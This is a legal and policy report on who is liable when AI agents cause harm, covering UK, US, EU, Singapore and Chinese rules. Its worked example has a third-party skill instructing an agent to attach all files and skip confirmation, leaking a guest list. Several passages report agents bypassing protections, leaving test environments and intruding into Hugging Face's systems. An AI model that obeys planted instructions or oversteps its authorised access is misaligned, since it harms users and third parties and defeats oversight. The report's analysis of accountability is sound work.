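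Consumer law comes closer to treating agents as employees. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces it in the UK, told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the same rules apply when an agent deals with their customers. Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if a third party designed or provides it. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover, according to the law firm Knights.

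None of these rules requires an agent to be loyal to its user. A US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require agents and, in effect, their providers to avoid self-dealing and follow users' instructions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

### A wrong order and a leaked guest list

Suppose a caterer in Leeds runs an OpenClaw agent with access to the firm's email, customer files and wholesaler account. The agent uses a rented model and a free ordering skill from a public registry. A customer has sent the caterer a wedding guest list with home addresses and food allergies.

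The caterer tells the agent to buy 20 bags of rice flour for the wedding. It buys 200 bags of almond flour and sends the guest list to the wholesaler with the order. The skill had instructed it to attach all related files and not to stop for confirmation.

| Claim under English law | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler against caterer, for the price | A reasonable supplier would have taken the order as genuine | The size of the order may have looked like a mistake |
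| Customer or guest against caterer, for the leak | The caterer broke data protection law and caused them loss or distress | The compensation may not justify the cost of suing |
| Caterer against model maker | The company broke its contract, or its carelessness caused a foreseeable loss | Contract terms that limit liability |
| Caterer against harness maker | A careless design or default setting caused the loss | The software was free, and the caterer could have changed the settings |
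| Caterer against skill author | The skill's instructions caused the loss, and the author was careless or dishonest | Finding the author |

The wholesaler has the simplest claim. English courts decide whether a contract exists by how the buyer's conduct would look to a reasonable seller, and this order came from the caterer's own account. The caterer could escape the contract if the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. A private customer whose agent bought the wrong thing online would often be better off, because UK consumers, unlike businesses, usually have a right to cancel such a purchase within 14 days.

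Courts have little experience of deciding what a program's owner "knew". In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court examined what the programmer knew when writing the code, found no awareness of a mistake and let the trades stand. This test suits a program with fixed rules but is much harder to apply to a language model, because its makers never decided how it should respond to a particular order.

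The customer's claim concerns the guest list. The caterer is the list's controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the personal data, and it must keep the list secure. Allergies are health data, which have extra protection. The customer must prove a breach and the damage it caused, but not which part of the agent failed. The caterer then avoids paying only if it proves that it was in no way responsible, which would be difficult for a firm that gave an agent its customer files and let it email outsiders.

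If the same agent belonged to a private person planning their own wedding, the guests would be in a weaker position. UK data protection law exempts purely personal or household activity, and consumer law binds only people acting in the course of business. Both laws could still apply to a company that hosted the agent. If the agent was self-hosted, the guests might have nobody to sue except the person who invited them, and they would need another legal basis to do so.

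### Passing the loss up the chain

After paying the wholesaler and the customer, the caterer may want to recover the money from the companies and people behind its software. It has contracts with some of them, but they usually wrote the terms. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms, though a small firm has to be willing to pay to argue the point in court.

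Without a useful contract, the caterer has to rely on negligence. It must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a foreseeable loss. English courts seldom compensate for purely financial losses, such as the price of unwanted flour, unless the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's interests. Defendants can also point to the caterer's own choices, such as giving its agent unrestricted access. Many developers do the same, but a court could still find it careless.

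According to Legal IT Insider, the UKJT concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. But as evidence of a harm accumulates, it becomes harder to call that harm unforeseeable. Anthropic has published how often its safeguards miss an action that exceeds the user's instructions, and security researchers have documented skills that leak data. This evidence helps deployers protect themselves, but it could also help a claimant prove that a developer knew of the risk. A developer worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer not to measure its failures, or not to publish them.

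Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but the law covers fewer kinds of harm. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets a consumer claim for injury or certain property damage by showing that a defective product caused it. If the almond flour had ended up in a cake and made a guest ill, the guest could claim against the caterer as the maker of the cake, without mentioning the software. The act would not cover the wasted money or the leak.

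The Law Commission's *Product liability* project, which reviews the act for the government, proposes to cover software and AI systems however a company supplies them. Courts could also presume a defect when the evidence is exceptionally difficult, and people could claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data. A leaked list is neither destroyed nor corrupted, so the guests might still have no claim under the new rules. The Commission is taking comments until 14 January 2027 and expects to make its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate.

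The EU is ahead. Its new product liability directive covers software and AI, and member states must implement it by December 2026, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. The directive applies only to products that go on the market after that, and it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The OpenClaw Foundation might benefit from this exemption, but a company that sold a finished agent built on OpenClaw would not.

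The skill's author is the person most directly at fault. If the author designed the skill to steal data, the caterer could also allege fraud, and the police could become involved. But the author may be known only by a username on a registry, with no address, and may have no money. The caterer is the easiest to find and has the most direct duties to the people who lost out, so it will probably bear most of the cost.

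The same company makes Muse's model and harness and runs the agent. It also has a contract with the customer, and UK law requires the contract's terms to be fair. It is therefore much clearer whom a Muse customer could bring a claim against than it is for an OpenClaw deployer.

### What UK regulators have done

Regulators can investigate harm that is too small for any one victim to sue over. The Information Commission (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. The enquiries follow reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 8 October 2026). The ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse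 for poor compliance".

Neely (2026) points out in *AI agents* that these are enquiries and that the ICO has not found anyone in breach. The ICO also announced that ten large AI developers had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. It added that current model training methods still make it difficult to comply with data protection law, and it is raising this with the government.

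On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which ran until 20 November. Its 37-page document sets out how the regulator currently reads the law on subjects such as security, accountability and automated decisions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The document is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code that the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

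Some of the ICO's questions concern evidence that the caterer's customer would need. They cover tamper-evident logs and six-part agent IDs, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). A log that nobody could secretly alter would show whether the skill, the model or the caterer's own instructions had caused the leak. The ICO has also acknowledged that when several companies contribute to one agent, it can be hard to work out which are controllers and which only process data on a controller's behalf.

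The ICO, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator, Ofcom, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. The forum had sounded less confident in April, when it described agents as outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a company's duty can be clear even when a regulator has trouble checking whether the company has met it.

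On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers, setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). They complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the complaint and criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services for citizens. A person whose agent fills in a benefits claim incorrectly could lose far more than the price of a small purchase.

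According to the CMA (2026), Meta told the regulator about its plans several weeks before launching Muse in the UK on 24 November, and changed its terms and conditions after discussions, making them fairer to consumers. The CMA expects suppliers to explain what each level of access and autonomy could mean for the customer. It also says that terms should not surprise people about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

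The norm lag here was close to zero, since the regulator used existing law to improve the terms before the product arrived. But this approach depends on having a company to negotiate with. OpenClaw needs no UK launch, and anyone in the country can download it. The CMA also encourages customers to check their agent's permissions regularly. This is sensible advice, but the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that many people won't keep doing it.

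### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event on 25 September that regulators should use existing consumer protection and product liability law before asking for new powers. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson objected to language that treats agents like people, because companies could use it to avoid responsibility for what their tools do.

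The FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the non-profit that measures AI models' time horizons. The inquiry is said to cover the safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan expects this to become an unofficial federal standard, requiring companies to keep permanent records of who authorised each task and with what limits.

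Ferguson was more protective of AI developers two years earlier, when, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued in dissent that the agency should not penalise a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool, and the FTC later withdrew the order. The same argument could protect a harness maker from blame for its deployers' conduct, but it is less help to a company whose own agents broke out of a test it was running.

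Ferguson also stressed in his dissent that the FTC must prove substantial injury that people could not avoid before it can call a practice unfair. This could be an obstacle in the Hugging Face case, since the company found no sign of harm to its public models and datasets. The FTC could instead allege deception if a company had made false claims about its safeguards. Victims cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, so they depend on the agency choosing to act or must find another legal basis for a claim.

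### Hacking without a human who meant to hack

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which an agent's owner may not have. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI that US hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm did not regard agents as independent of their creators. But it is difficult to hold those creators liable under the act if they never intended a break-in.

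In the Morris worm case, Robert Morris argued that the act required prosecutors to prove he meant to cause damage. The appeal court disagreed, ruling that it was enough that he intended to access the computers without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, but by the company's account its models reached Hugging Face without permission. A prosecutor would still have to show that a person intended that unauthorised access. The UK's Computer Misuse Act is similar, since its basic offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised.

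The gap is limited. A deployer who tells an agent to break into a competitor's network has the intent the law requires, and using an agent is no defence. Hugging Face could also sue for negligence over an accidental intrusion, though it would have to prove its losses. Legislators could close the rest of the gap by punishing recklessness, which means knowingly and unreasonably taking a serious risk. They would need to draft such a law narrowly, because courts disagreed for years about how far the existing act reached, until the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading in 2021.

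### Many hands and no traceable owner

Several people often contribute to one failure. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the many-hands problem and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it. In the caterer's case, the skill author could blame the model for taking an instruction too literally, and the model company could blame the caterer for installing the skill. No one party has all the evidence either, because the caterer has the transcripts but only the model company can investigate why its model responded as it did.

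Under English law, when several people are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and that defendant can then pursue the others. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to its patients, also stay with the defendant whoever does the work. The UKJT's final statement added an analysis of how these non-delegable duties apply to AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

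A victim has a bigger problem if nobody was careless. The model, harness and skill may all meet a reasonable standard, and the caterer may supervise the agent sensibly, but the agent could still make a rare but serious mistake. Negligence law then leaves the loss with the victim, and with enough agents at work there could be many such losses. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, would make a developer or deployer pay, and they could spread the cost through prices or insurance.

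None of these claims can proceed if the victim can't find a defendant. English courts can order a company that holds a wrongdoer's details to reveal them, so a victim of a hosted agent can start by seeking the user's details from the host. An OpenClaw agent may leave only an email address and a rented server in another country. If it runs an open model on a home computer, there may be no model company with a billing record either. Agent IDs could help victims find the owner, if deployers used them.

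### Counting agents that can copy themselves

Lawyers also have to decide what counts as one agent, a question that Yonathan Arbel and colleagues examine in a forthcoming article, *How to Count AIs*. Suppose the caterer opens ten branches and gives each a copy of its agent. The copies start with the same files, then build up different memories. If three of them leak guest lists, it is unclear whether three agents have each failed once or one agent has failed three times.

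The answer hardly matters for compensation, because each customer claims for their own loss and the same firm pays. A fine based on turnover doesn't depend on the number of agents either. The copies matter more when a court considers what the caterer knew. A firm that learned of the first leak and left nine identical agents running would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

A court order to shut down "the agent" could leave a copy running on another machine. A judge can avoid this by ordering the caterer to stop sending out customers' files by any means. Rules that apply to each agent separately, such as compulsory registration or insurance, must define what counts as one agent before anyone can comply with them.

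## Does the EU AI Act fit agents?

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI agents, although it never defines them. Liability law mostly applies after someone has suffered a loss, while the Act gives companies duties before they sell an AI system and for as long as people use it. Its drafters borrowed this method from product safety law, under which the maker of a toy or a lift checks it against a list of requirements and declares that it complies. An agent is harder to check this way because it can keep changing after the sale.

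### How the Act sorts AI

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically combines an interface with a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The Commission therefore considers the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

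The Act bans a few practices outright, such as harmful manipulation, and reserves most of its other requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products. The more important route for agents is a list of high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Whether a system falls under the list depends on its intended purpose, which is the use described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents by its provider (whoever puts it on the market, usually the developer), so running unattended for a month or being able to spend its owner's money does not in itself make an agent high-risk.

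Companies that make general-purpose AI models have separate duties. They must document their models and tell developers who build on them what the models can and cannot do. The Act treats the most capable models as possible sources of "systemic risk", and their makers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Autonomy and tool use can help put a model in this group.

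A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet the systemic-risk duties. Companies that sign it must assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. They must also test models with tools attached, as in an agent, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the 24 signatories. Meta refused to sign, so it must show another way that its models comply. Only formal standards, not the code, create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

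### Classifying three agents

A personal assistant that only sorted a customer's email would not be high-risk, because that use is not on the high-risk list. But companies sell these assistants as able to do almost anything, and an agent that can read email can also read job applications. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a developer presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose and the system is high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's advertisements show the agent ranking job applicants.

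On this reading, a general assistant is high-risk unless its developer clearly excludes the listed uses in every document, from the instructions to the sales material. The developer does not have to change the agent itself. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor.

Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to design interactive AI systems, even those outside the high-risk class, so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's guidance on this rule lists agents as an example, according to AAIF, an industry foundation. A landlord who receives an email from a tenant's AI agent should therefore be able to tell that a machine wrote it. The tenant has no duties under the Act, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

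Suppose a hotel group in Lyon runs an agent that reads job applications every morning, scores them and drafts a shortlist. The Act lists recruitment as high-risk but makes exceptions for minor roles, so an agent that only converted CVs into a standard format might not count as high-risk. The hotel's agent does count, because it evaluates people's personal characteristics, and the exceptions never apply to such profiling. It would still be high-risk if a manager approved the shortlist, or if the work were divided among several agents, since the European Commission's draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

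Once the high-risk rules apply, the agent's developer must manage its risks, declare its accuracy, register it in an EU database and design it so that people can oversee it. In most cases the developer checks its own compliance, without outside approval. The hotel must appoint competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it as the developer instructs, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using the agent. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the agent's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Public bodies, unlike private employers, must also assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

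The hotel could also take on the developer's duties. If it used a general assistant to screen job applicants when the developer had excluded recruitment, it would have changed the agent's purpose and would become the provider under the Act. Adding one line to AGENTS.md could be enough to make that change. The original developer would normally have to help with documents and testing, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk uses. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these changes of role.

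An OpenClaw agent on a home computer falls largely outside the Act. Its owner is exempt if the use is purely personal. The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, engage in banned practices or come under the transparency rules. People can use OpenClaw for almost anything, so a regulator could argue that it is high-risk under the Commission's draft and loses the exemption. The OpenClaw Foundation could reply that it publishes a harness without a model, and that a system is on the market only if somebody supplies it commercially.

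If the home agent uses a rented model from Anthropic or OpenAI, that company still has its duties as a model maker. The maker of an open model has lighter duties, unless the model is capable enough to pose systemic risk.

| Agent | High-risk? | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted personal assistant | Yes, unless its developer consistently excludes the listed uses | Developer and model maker, but not a private customer |
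| Hiring agent | Yes | Developer, model maker and employer |
| Open-source agent at home | Probably not | Model maker, and possibly the harness maker on transparency |

Real cases will often be less clear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

### Products that keep changing

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party's role is clear. A persistent agent fits none of these assumptions well. Its abilities grow when its deployer installs a skill, and its risks depend on which accounts it can reach. Third parties often make its tools, and the Act usually counts these toolmakers as neither model makers nor system providers. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information.

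Some of the Act's tests also suit agents poorly. The accuracy requirement depends on answers being right or wrong, but an agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is correct.

The rules on human oversight partly support the criticism. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, with a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". The hotel could stop its hiring agent and redo the shortlist, but it could not recall the rejection emails. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that developers specify. That seems too pessimistic, since deployers must follow the instructions for use, and developers could include a daily review in them. The review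 might still miss errors, however. Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, but this is a weak remedy for approval fatigue.

The rules on monitoring after sale are the best evidence that the Act doesn't treat risk as fixed. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, and Article 72 requires them to keep collecting and analysing data on how it performs. Deployers must also watch for risks and suspend use if a serious one appears. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this approach suits agents better than the accuracy test does. But they object that Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and that regulators still depend on periodic reports. The monitoring rules should work much better for hosted agents than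 for self-hosted ones, whose developers can't see the logs.

The rules on substantial modification are harder to apply. A substantial modification is a change that the developer's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. Changes that the developer described in advance don't count, so an agent's growing memory need not require a new assessment. But suppose the hotel's agent decides, from its own notes, to start emailing applicants' current employers for references. Nobody has altered the software, and the agent's purpose is still recruitment, so it is unclear whether this is a substantial modification. If it is, the Act doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for it, because the rule that transfers a developer's duties covers people and companies that modify a system, not a system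 that modifies itself.

The code of practice partly addresses these issues, since under it model makers should consider how models adapt and whether they could evade oversight. It suggests safeguards such as ways to identify agents but doesn't require them, and Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific guidance on emergency stops.

### The case for the Act

The best defence of the Act is that its high-risk rules depend on what people use AI for, so they don't become obsolete when the technology changes. The hotel's agent is high-risk for the same reason as an older program that scored CVs with a fixed formula. Lawmakers did not have to foresee OpenClaw for the rules to cover it, and a developer cannot avoid them by building the same service differently.

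The duties on model makers also help cover agents that the rules on systems miss. If Anthropic makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions, an OpenClaw user benefits even if no regulator could find their computer. It may also be right to leave most personal assistants out of the high-risk class. An agent that sorts email hardly needs the same assessment as one that decides who gets a job interview. Data protection, consumer and liability law still apply to the email agent.

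The Act can also be updated. The Commission reviews the high-risk list every year and can add uses without a full new law, much as Bennett Moses recommended for technology rules in general. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves conclude that the Act's main problem is how well it fits agents, not whether it covers them.

This defence is convincing for an agent with one defined job, but less so for a general assistant, whose access lets it do serious harm whatever its stated purpose. The Commission can add new uses only within the eight existing areas, and managing someone's private email and bank account is in none of them. Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to make broad access a reason for stricter duties.

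### Two years behind OpenClaw

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, almost two years before AutoGPT appeared. Negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models late in the process.

| Date | The Act | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| March 2023 | | Richards releases AutoGPT |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | |
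| November 2025 | Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties | Steinberger publishes OpenClaw's first version |
| 29 June 2026 | Council approves the postponement | |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and enforcement of the model rules begin | |
| 8 September 2026 | | Meta launches Muse in the United States |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the listed uses | |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products | |

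The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, about eight months after OpenClaw's first version and five weeks before Muse. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records the final vote to postpone them. The hotel's developer now has until December 2027 to comply, two years after OpenClaw appeared and more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards are supposed to tell companies how to meet the Act's broad requirements, and the European Commission wanted them in place before the rules applied. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI companies, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The delay spares companies from complying with requirements they can't yet test for, but it leaves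 job applicants without the Act's protection while employers adopt hiring agents.

Some older agents may avoid the high-risk duties for longer. These duties do not apply to most systems already on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. Developers update agents so often that few could rely on this exemption for long, although they may dispute which updates are significant.

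### Who enforces the Act

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, will enforce most of the high-risk rules. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The June amendments put it in charge of most systems built by the developer of the underlying model. If Meta offered Muse in the EU, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and its model. If a company sold an agent combining OpenClaw with a rented Claude model, a national authority would supervise that company and the AI Office would supervise Anthropic. An investigator might need evidence from both companies to explain one failure.

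By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for the AI Act, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a model maker up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). But it has few people for this work. The office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units with many other tasks. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

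Low pay makes it hard for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues put its salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR. The UK institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office has no clear plan for obtaining the computing power it needs to test the most advanced models. The Commission has invited bids for outside help with evaluating the safety and security of agents, which could fill part of the gap.

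The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Euronews also reported on the case in October, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

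The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That may cover the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers, and the duties on systemic-risk models expressly include risks that arise from development. If the exemption covers these tests, the Act will not regulate the agents behind the most serious incidents of 2026, though it will regulate an agent that ranks hotel staff. The systemic-risk duties had applied for almost a year when the intrusion happened, but the AI Office could not yet impose fines.

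## What have other governments written for agents?

Governments outside the EU have responded to AI agents faster than the AI Act's drafters could, but little of what they have written is law. Some of it is advice, some is promises by companies, and the most detailed American proposal is a bill that Congress has not passed. The binding rules cover only part of the field, such as office computers in Chinese state bodies.

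| Instrument | Date in 2026 | Legal force | Whom it covers | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force from 1 January | State law | Developers of the most advanced models | Safety plans and incident reports |
| China's OpenClaw notices | March | Orders within the state | State bodies, state firms and banks | No OpenClaw on office devices |
| China's notice on devices | 6 November | Ministry notice | Makers of devices with preinstalled agents | Tests, risk assessments and reviewed updates |
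| China's Implementation Opinions | 8 May | Government policy | Mainly regulators | Oversight that depends on the risk |
| Singapore's framework | 22 January | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Limits, accountable people, controls and training |
| White House commitments | 29 September | Voluntary | Six technology companies | Internal controls and outside audits |
| AI AGENT Act | Introduced 21 July | Bill, not in force | Agent providers and large platforms | Loyalty to users, a registry and access to platforms |

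### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, two months after OpenClaw's first version. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework designed specifically for agents.

Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) describes the framework's four parts as steps for organisations. They should assess the risks and limit an agent's powers before using it, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's lifecycle, and inform and train its users. For example, a hotel group with a hiring agent might decide in advance which accounts the agent can access and name a manager responsible for its shortlists.

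Organisations can ignore this advice without penalty, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The framework covers agents from outside suppliers as well as those an organisation builds itself. A court deciding whether the hotel had taken reasonable care could consider whether it had followed the government's guidance.

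Singapore's framework builds on one from 2020 for AI in general, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The country's Cyber Security Agency had published a discussion paper on securing agents a few months before the new framework came out (Inside Privacy, 2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the January text as Version 1.0, and the authority can revise guidance like this without asking parliament to amend a law.

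Singapore moved this early by issuing a framework without legal force. The framework also addresses only organisations, so it doesn't cover a student who runs an OpenClaw agent at home or many of the people who write skills.

### How China restricted OpenClaw within four months

In early March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report related apps already installed so the apps could be checked and possibly removed. These details come from unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some employees could not install the program even on personal phones that used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Parashuraman's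 *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported that Reuters could not immediately verify the notices.

In the same week, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

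The restrictions came quickly because the state imposed them as an owner and employer. A ministry needs no new law to decide what its staff may install at work. The notices named a program and told people to keep it out, so nobody had to define an AI agent or work out how to supervise the program safely. Officials did not need to prove that OpenClaw had caused harm, because refusing it caused little disruption. It had not existed in October, so a bank could still work without it in March.

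But the notices had limited coverage. They did not stop a bank clerk from running an agent on a home computer, or a private company from giving one its customers' files. A rule that names one program can also fail to cover competing programs and renamed copies, although the request to report "related apps" suggests that officials had thought of this.

Local authorities were meanwhile subsidising private companies to adopt the same software, according to The Daily Perspective's *China rushes to contain OpenClaw* (2026). They too were following national policy, because Beijing wanted agents to spread through the economy even as it kept OpenClaw away from state data. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, had announced a target of more than 70% adoption for agents and new smart devices by 2027, which the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on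 Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) repeats.

### China's national rules on agents

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued China's first national policy on agents, the Implementation Opinions, on 8 May. This was less than six months after the first version of OpenClaw. The regulator justified the policy on the grounds that agents' autonomy and high-level permissions could lead to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

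China's Opinions on AI agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. In every case the user keeps the right to know and the final say.

The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which group, so an agent's developer can't tell whether a $20 payment needs authorisation each time or one general permission is enough. Approval fatigue also weakens the guarantee of a final say.

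Under the Opinions, oversight depends on where an organisation uses the agent. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely mostly on self-assessment, reporting, platforms' own rules and industry self-regulation. A recall could work for a hosted agent but not for OpenClaw running on a home computer.

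*智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), a commentary from the University of Hong Kong, contrasts China's top-down approach, which sets out 19 priority uses, with Singapore's bottom-up one. But the Chinese document is less strict than this contrast suggests. Much of it instructs officials to study, explore or improve something, and regulators need more specific rules before they can hold a company to it. The document is therefore broad but imprecise, and for now it lacks legal force.

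Several bodies have begun to fill in the details:

- A major standards committee published a 90-page report on agent safety, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter, sees in it a shift from one-off warnings about OpenClaw to more systematic governance.
- In June China issued its first national standard for connecting agents, which provides for "digital ID cards", as Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported.
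- In September the government released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which pays more attention to agents. It is not mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

Industry has also made promises. Baidu and other companies signed a pact on agents and personal data in July, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organisations launched a broader convention with eight measures covering areas such as trust, security and user protection. 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) lists Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant and Douyin among the founders. The convention is formally self-regulation, but the research institute that led it belongs to the industry ministry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese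 Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Companies that ignore it may therefore face consequences beyond damage to their reputation.

The industry ministry's notice of 6 November has more practical force. It covers phones, tablets and wearables with a preinstalled agent, according to a Xinhua report, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026). The ministry will refine the tests that devices undergo before they can connect to the network, and the notice calls for risk assessments and for controls on permissions, data security and how agents carry out tasks. Phones in China already need approval to connect, so the ministry could add checks on agents to an existing process, much as US regulators used exchanges to control automated trading.

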